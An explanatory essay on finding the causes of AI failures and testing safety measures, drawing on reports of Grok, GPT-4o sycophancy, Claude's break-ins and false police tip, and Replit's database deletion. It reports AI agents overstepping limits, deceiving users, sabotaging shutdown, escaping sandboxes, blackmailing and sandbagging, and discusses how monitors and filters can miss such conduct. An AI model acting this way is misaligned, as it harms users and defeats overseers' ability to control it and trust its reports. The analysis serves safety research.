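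xAI deleted the instructions and then simulated the conversations that had triggered the offensive posts, to confirm that it had solved the problem. This was a good way to test the explanation, because xAI removed the suspected cause and left the model unchanged. The timing also favours the update over the model's training. But xAI published no rates and did not say how many reruns it had done. Readers therefore can't tell whether one line was enough to cause the posts or whether it took all three. Some journalists had suspected a different line in Grok's published instructions, which told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. xAI removed that line on 8 July but did not include it among the three, and did not say whether it had tested it.

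xAI also described the update as independent of the underlying language model. That is true of the code, but the posts may have depended on both. Another model might have ignored the same three lines, and xAI could have checked by giving them to one. The users who wrote extremist posts were probably a further cause, since an instruction to reflect a post's tone does no harm if the tone is harmless. The update very probably caused the failure, but outsiders cannot check how much each line contributed.

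OpenAI had a similar problem with a less specific remedy. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that the update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI added that it had introduced a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It suspected that the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Its standard tests had looked good before the release, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

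OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, since the users and the product stayed much the same. But it reversed every change at once, so it cannot show which one was responsible.

To separate the effects of the changes, OpenAI would have had to train further versions. If flattery appears only when two changes occur together, adding either one alone to the old model won't cause it, so both will look harmless, but removing either one from the new model will stop it. An investigator who suspects a combination should therefore start from the version that failed and remove one change at a time.

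Anthropic tried something close to this with Mythos 5. Anthropic had left out some training exercises meant to teach the model to accept failure when a task was impossible, so it resumed training from a mid-training version with a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, the new model scored an average of 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Leaving out the exercises probably contributed to the model's behaviour, but Anthropic did not find a single root cause, and the comparison cannot show where the biased reasoning originally came from.

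### Two failures with less evidence about the cause

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious behaviour during tests and internal work. Claude exploited a software flaw on an outside server, submitted real forms that it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

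Failures with the same label can have different causes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. A research model submitted a real government form after either its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. A clearer warning on the page might have prevented the first failure, and a more reliable practice copy might have prevented the second.

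The best-documented example is a false tip that Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. The model was carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which asked for information about an unsolved homicide. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the message as spam, and Anthropic found it on 28 September.

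Anthropic tentatively interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. A rival explanation is that the model understood that the police would read the tip and sent it anyway to complete the task. Both explanations fit the instructions, which barred the model from logging in or sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms. Both also fit the blank name and contact fields, which were optional and asked for information the model had been told not to share. The random choice of page is slightly more helpful because it makes it unlikely that the model sought out the police or the homicide.

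Anthropic could test its interpretation by running the same task on a copy of the website. If Claude mistook the form for an exercise, a notice that detectives read every message should sharply reduce the number of false tips. A rule against submitting forms would be less informative, because it might stop the model under either explanation. For now, the gap in the instructions is a likely contributing cause, and the evidence about deception is thin.

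There is even less public evidence about a July 2025 incident in which an agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a live database. The investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes. It deleted the database anyway, then falsely told him that he could not restore the data. It had also fabricated records. When asked to explain, it said it had panicked.

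Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live production database. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases. Masad also promised a review of what had happened, but in June 2026 AI Investigations still listed the case as having no published investigation.

This case alone shows that access to the live data was a necessary cause, because the agent could not have deleted the data without it. Why the agent issued the command is still unknown. It may have lost track of Lemkin's instruction, given it too little weight, or mistaken the live database for a test copy. The agent's claim that it panicked does not help to choose between these explanations, especially as it had given false information about restoring the data. If Replit still has the necessary records,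 it could compare reruns with the instruction at different points in the transcript, or with the database clearly labeled.

### Anecdotes, controls and rates

People may be tempted to read too much into a single transcript, even when the failure is well documented. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers relied too heavily on anecdotes and too readily saw human traits in their animals, and that some AI researchers are repeating these mistakes.

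The chimpanzee Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed about the water and then about the bird. Nobody can tell which from that one occasion, because both explanations predict the same two signs. A researcher would have to vary the situation, for instance by showing her a bird away from water.

Anthropic researchers defend case studies of misbehaving models as concrete starting points that let developers measure similar failures and build safeguards. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism is compatible with this use, because it applies when researchers infer a motive from a transcript without checking whether a simpler mechanism would have produced the same behaviour.

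Researchers can often make that check, as a 2025 dispute about shutdown showed. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models mathematics problems and warned them partway through that their computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, although Palisade had told it to allow the shutdown. Palisade had also told it to finish the problems, and it could not obey both instructions, but some readers took the sabotage as a sign of self-preservation.

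Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested this rival explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was mostly about completing the task. They then changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The sabotage disappeared in Gemini, o3, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini.

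The result counts against self-preservation as the cause, but not decisively, because a model with only a weak tendency to avoid shutdown might also obey a firm instruction. Suppose that clearer wording would end the sabotage with probability .95 if ambiguity was the cause and .30 if self-preservation was. The result then favours ambiguity by a likelihood ratio of about 3. Palisade later reported that some models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to interfere. Ambiguity is therefore a good explanation of the behaviour that Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied, but it may not explain the sabotage in every model.

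Controls help to explain a behaviour, while a comparison of how common it is requires many runs of each model. Anthropic compared eight of its Claude models in two simulated scenarios. In the first, a model could solve a security exercise only by going outside its stated limits, and Anthropic counted the runs with a severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into someone else's system. In the second, a model could complete coding tasks only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, a closed test environment, and Anthropic counted the runs in which it tried:

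| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anecdotes would hide most of these differences. At these rates, someone who ran the security exercise 30 times with each model would have a 98 percent chance of seeing even Sonnet 5 take a severely harmful action at least once. They could then publish one alarming transcript per model, although Mythos 5 took such actions almost seven times as often as Sonnet 5.

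Anthropic's rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because its automated tester actively tried to provoke misconduct, and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. The ranking of models also changes with the scenario. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5 but took far fewer severely harmful actions. UK AISI describes its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads its transcripts may miss some cases of misconduct. If an agent built on one of these models deletes a customer's files, the customer cannot tell from such rates whether the agent was taking a forbidden shortcut or a faulty tool sent the command to the wrong folder. To find out, an investigator needs the agent's logs and, if possible, a rerun with the tool repaired.

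## Testing a safety measure from one deployment

People often test a safety measure by starting with a deployment in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a firm gives an AI agent access to its customers' files and adds a check that blocks any deletion a manager has not approved. After a year the firm has lost no files, and it credits the check. Here Y is the loss of a file, and the firm chose this year because Y = 0, so the year alone cannot show what kept the files safe.

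### Rival explanations for a clean record

The year could have looked just as clean even if the check had done nothing. The table lists the firm's explanation and four rival explanations, each with a trace that would favour it over the others.

| Explanation | Trace that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The check worked | The log shows the agent ordering an unapproved deletion, the check refusing it and the file surviving |
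| No dangerous situation arose | The agent's tasks never gave it a reason to delete anything, and the log contains no attempts |
| The agent lacked the ability | On a copy of the system without the check, the agent tries its best to delete a file and fails |
| Another barrier acted | A deletion got past the check, but a backup restored the file |
| The failure went unseen | An independent count finds files missing that nobody had reported |

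If the measure is training rather than a check, there will be no refusals to find. The best trace is then a log in which the agent had a reason and the means to delete a file but left it alone.

Investigators should also confirm that the measure was running. Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anyone who assumed they were on could have counted each harmless chat as evidence that they worked. Contractors doing paid work probably wrote little that needed blocking anyway.

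An agent's failure at a task is weak evidence that it lacks the ability if it may have failed on purpose. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warns that models may recognise a test and "sandbag" it by deliberately performing below their ability. A model might do this to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce monitoring.

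Finding unseen failures requires looking beyond the cases that raised an alarm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for more cases like the four in which Claude had broken into outside systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

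The first scan found no sign of internet access in about 98 percent of the transcripts, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful rate of break-ins. Finding all four known incidents also does not prove that the search was thorough, because a search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and a different kind of incident might be harder to find.

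### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

The same competing explanations apply when a company claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) as low. It had rated the risk as very low in February, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". In others, Anthropic says it expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and considers it very unlikely that it has missed a severe form that pervades a model's behaviour. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and tests of those models.

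Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances. It says only that they are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from hidden misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

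The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge Anthropic's account of its tests and monitoring, but they did not check it against the underlying transcripts or run their own tests for the review. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would have given the monitoring too much credit, even if every example in it was accurate. The same problem arises when a shipowner decides whether to release the evidence of scorching.

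Which explanation is right matters because later models may be more capable. Suppose one company's model would succeed at a harmful task in 1 percent of attempts without safeguards, and its safeguards stop 90 percent of those successes. Another company's model would succeed in 10 percent of attempts, and its safeguards stop 99 percent of those successes. Both models cause harm in one attempt in a thousand, so their records look alike. If the next version of each model could succeed every time without safeguards, the first company's safeguards would let through 10 percent of attempts and the second company's 1 percent. This assumes the new models are no better at evading safeguards, which is optimistic.

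METR had also counted a clean record as evidence in March, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. The review agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was "very low but not negligible". METR was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability.

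That was a reasonable use of a clean record. If a very dangerous model had an 80 percent chance of causing a major incident in its first weeks, and a safe one had almost none, a quiet start would cut the odds that the model was very dangerous to about a fifth of what they had been. But it would hardly help show whether a safe model had a clean record because its abilities were weak or because its safeguards were good. A model that could wait for a better opportunity would also have had a quiet start.

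In the same review, METR judged that Anthropic had thin evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its employees and had made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks. It had judged how well the model could conceal its reasoning without first training it to do so as well as possible. METR also complained that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion, an omission that lets almost any test result look reassuring.

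So in October METR relied most on an explanation for which it had found Anthropic's evidence weak in March, though the models were different and METR makes its own measurements of ability. METR had much greater access to Anthropic's data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. That is a reason to doubt that limited ability will keep the risk low for long, although skill at research is not the same as skill at covert sabotage.

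### Breaches, interceptions and clean runs

A *breach* is a case in which the harm, Y, happened despite the measure. One breach refutes the claim that the measure always prevents Y, just as one ship that loses power but misses the bridge shows that losing power is not sufficient for a collision. A breach does not refute the weaker claim that the measure makes Y less likely. For example, seat belts reduce the risk of death even though some passengers die wearing them.

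A breach can also show how a safety measure fails, provided the investigator checks whether the measure was in place. Claude's four break-ins happened during tests that were supposed to run offline, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The incidents refute any claim that Anthropic's tests were always isolated. They provide little evidence about whether a properly isolated test could contain a model that was trying to get out, because these models did not have to defeat the isolation.

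An *interception* is a case in which the measure stopped something harmful. If the record shows that the danger was real, that the measure acted, and that events then took a different course, one interception proves that the measure can work. In the file example, the log would have to show an order to delete a file that the firm needed, followed by a refusal that left the file intact. The investigator would also need to rule out a later barrier that would have saved the file anyway, such as a backup.

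Public claims of interceptions often leave out some of the information needed to judge whether a safety measure worked. In a statement reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons. If the requests were dangerous and the models could have answered them usefully, the filters worked. But Amodei acknowledged that filters strict enough to miss very little will block many harmless requests.

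The number of requests a filter blocks is a poor measure of how many dangerous requests it stops. Suppose 10 in a million requests are dangerous, and a filter blocks all of them along with 1 percent of the rest. It will block about 10,000 harmless requests and 10 dangerous ones, so about one block in a thousand stops a dangerous request. To show that a particular block did so, an investigator has to examine the request itself.

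A *clean run* is a series of trials without a failure, and it only limits how high the failure rate can be. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For 300 trials,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = .05, so p ≈ .01

The firm can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. For any large number of trials n, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

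The calculation uses only the number of trials and the absence of failures, so it doesn't show why there were none. The limit applies to the whole deployment, including the agent's tasks, its abilities and every other barrier. If the agent had a reason to delete a file in only 3 of the 300 trials, the deployment tested the check at most three times. With three tests, the upper limit on how often the check fails when needed is 63 percent.

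The trials may also be less independent than they look. If the firm ran 10 tasks 30 times each, and each task gives the same result every time, it has only 10 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26 percent. If its monitoring detects only half of all failures, the 1 percent limit applies to the failures it would detect, and the limit on all failures is about 2 percent.

A test that deliberately creates the danger avoids some of these problems, but the model may already know about the test. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that several later models never did so in the same test, after Anthropic had changed its training. The danger was present in this test, and the later models could probably still write a threatening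 email. But Anthropic cautioned that the models' prior knowledge of the test might have influenced the results, so a new scenario would test the training better.

### Which of OpenAI's measures one deployment could test

In August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions and by pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run. On 20 September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. The September incident is evidence against the August restrictions only if they already covered the research model.

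In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access. One connection to the internet would refute this claim. A period without connections would be weaker evidence for it, since the models may never have tried to connect. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by having its strongest models continually test the containment. Their failed attempts are real tests of the measure, as long as they are trying as hard as they can.

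OpenAI also says that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is the easiest of the measures to test in a single deployment, because OpenAI can give the order at any time and measure the delay. A single stop that took a minute would refute the claim, and a 20-second stop would show that the system can meet it. Neither result would show whether anyone would notice a problem and give the order in time.

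Two other measures depend mainly on people's judgement. OpenAI now writes *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. A single deployment can refute a premise of such an argument, for instance if the model does something the safety case rules out. If no incident occurs, that cannot confirm the whole argument, because the deployment may never have tested the doubtful premise.

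OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before its release. If reviewers found a serious fault and OpenAI fixed it before release, the record could show that the review worked. But if they approved a model that then caused no trouble, there may have been nothing to catch. It would help to know whether reviewers have ever held a model back, and what they found when they did.

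### Naming a safety lead in a team of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures meant to make teams of AI agents as careful as a single agent. In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions told them to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents could not do both, so each program showed which goal they had favoured.

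An ordinary team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder. In some teams, the manager also named one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and was allowed to change anyone's code. In others, the manager wrote a safety document for everyone. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models and tested the programs on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

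| Compared with an ordinary team | Extra share of sepsis cases caught | Part of the gain linked to testing, finding and fixing problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both | 32 points | 62% |

Naming a safety lead increased the number of sepsis patients the program caught by about seven out of 28, on average. Other arrangements, such as having agents review each other's work or telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety, did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents. A lead alone gave uneven results with two of the models, and combining a lead with a document was the most reliable arrangement.

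Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in ordinary teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to fix it once they knew. Most of the benefit of having a lead disappeared when the analysis accounted for these three behaviours, as expected if a lead works by making them more common.

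This explanation is less certain than the average effect. The researchers assigned the leads but not the behaviours, so another factor could have made a team more likely both to test its program and to write a good one. They used a Claude model to identify the behaviours in transcripts, and told it beforehand how well each program had performed. The model had to support each finding with a quotation, which limits hindsight bias but may not eliminate it.

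The effect also varied between tasks. In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. The lead alone helped only some models, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. All five models were Anthropic's, and both tasks set safety against a business goal, so the 26 points may not apply to another company's agents or to ordinary work.

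With Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary teams caught almost as many sepsis cases as single agents did, so a good result from one Sonnet team with a lead would be little evidence of whether the lead helped. But one team's transcripts could show the lead running the finished program, finding that it was sending sick patients home, and correcting a colleague's code, after which the program caught those patients.

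### When to switch the measure off

When developers can remove a safety measure cleanly and simulate the harm it is meant to prevent, the best test is often a rerun without it. The firm could run its agent 300 times with the check and 300 times without it. If the agent deleted files in 60 of the runs without the check and in none of the runs with it, the check would very probably be the reason for the difference. If the agent deleted nothing in either set, the check made no visible difference, and the firm should consider the other explanations for its clean year.

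The starting point of each run matters most when failures are rare. If the agent deletes a file in one out of 10,000 runs without the check, there is a 97 percent chance that 300 runs without the check will include no deletions. The firm would learn more by starting each run just before the agent has a reason to delete something.

Switching off one measure may not show whether it works if another does the same job. Suppose the firm has both the check and a setting that makes its files read-only, and either is enough to protect them. Removing just one will change nothing, so both will look useless even though the files need at least one of them. To see what each does, the firm would have to remove both, then restore each on its own. A comparison can also mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves well with or without the measure.

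Developers cannot switch off training within a rerun, so they need another version of the model. Returning to an older version may reverse several changes at once, as OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o did. A rerun also cannot show how a measure affects people outside the system. If a filter's reputation discourages people from asking for dangerous help, replaying old requests without the filter will miss that benefit.

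Sometimes switching a measure off is too dangerous. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that tests with safeguards disabled can let a model probe beyond the test environment. In Claude's four break-ins, for example, the models ran without the safeguards built into Anthropic's released products, as is standard in cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic relied on isolation that turned out to be missing. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and view someone's personal information, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

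Before investigators remove one barrier, they should test the barrier that will contain the consequences. If a mistake could help someone make a weapon, they should leave the filter on and send it both dangerous and harmless requests, without letting a model answer them. This measures how often the filter catches dangerous requests, but not whether the model could have given useful answers to them.
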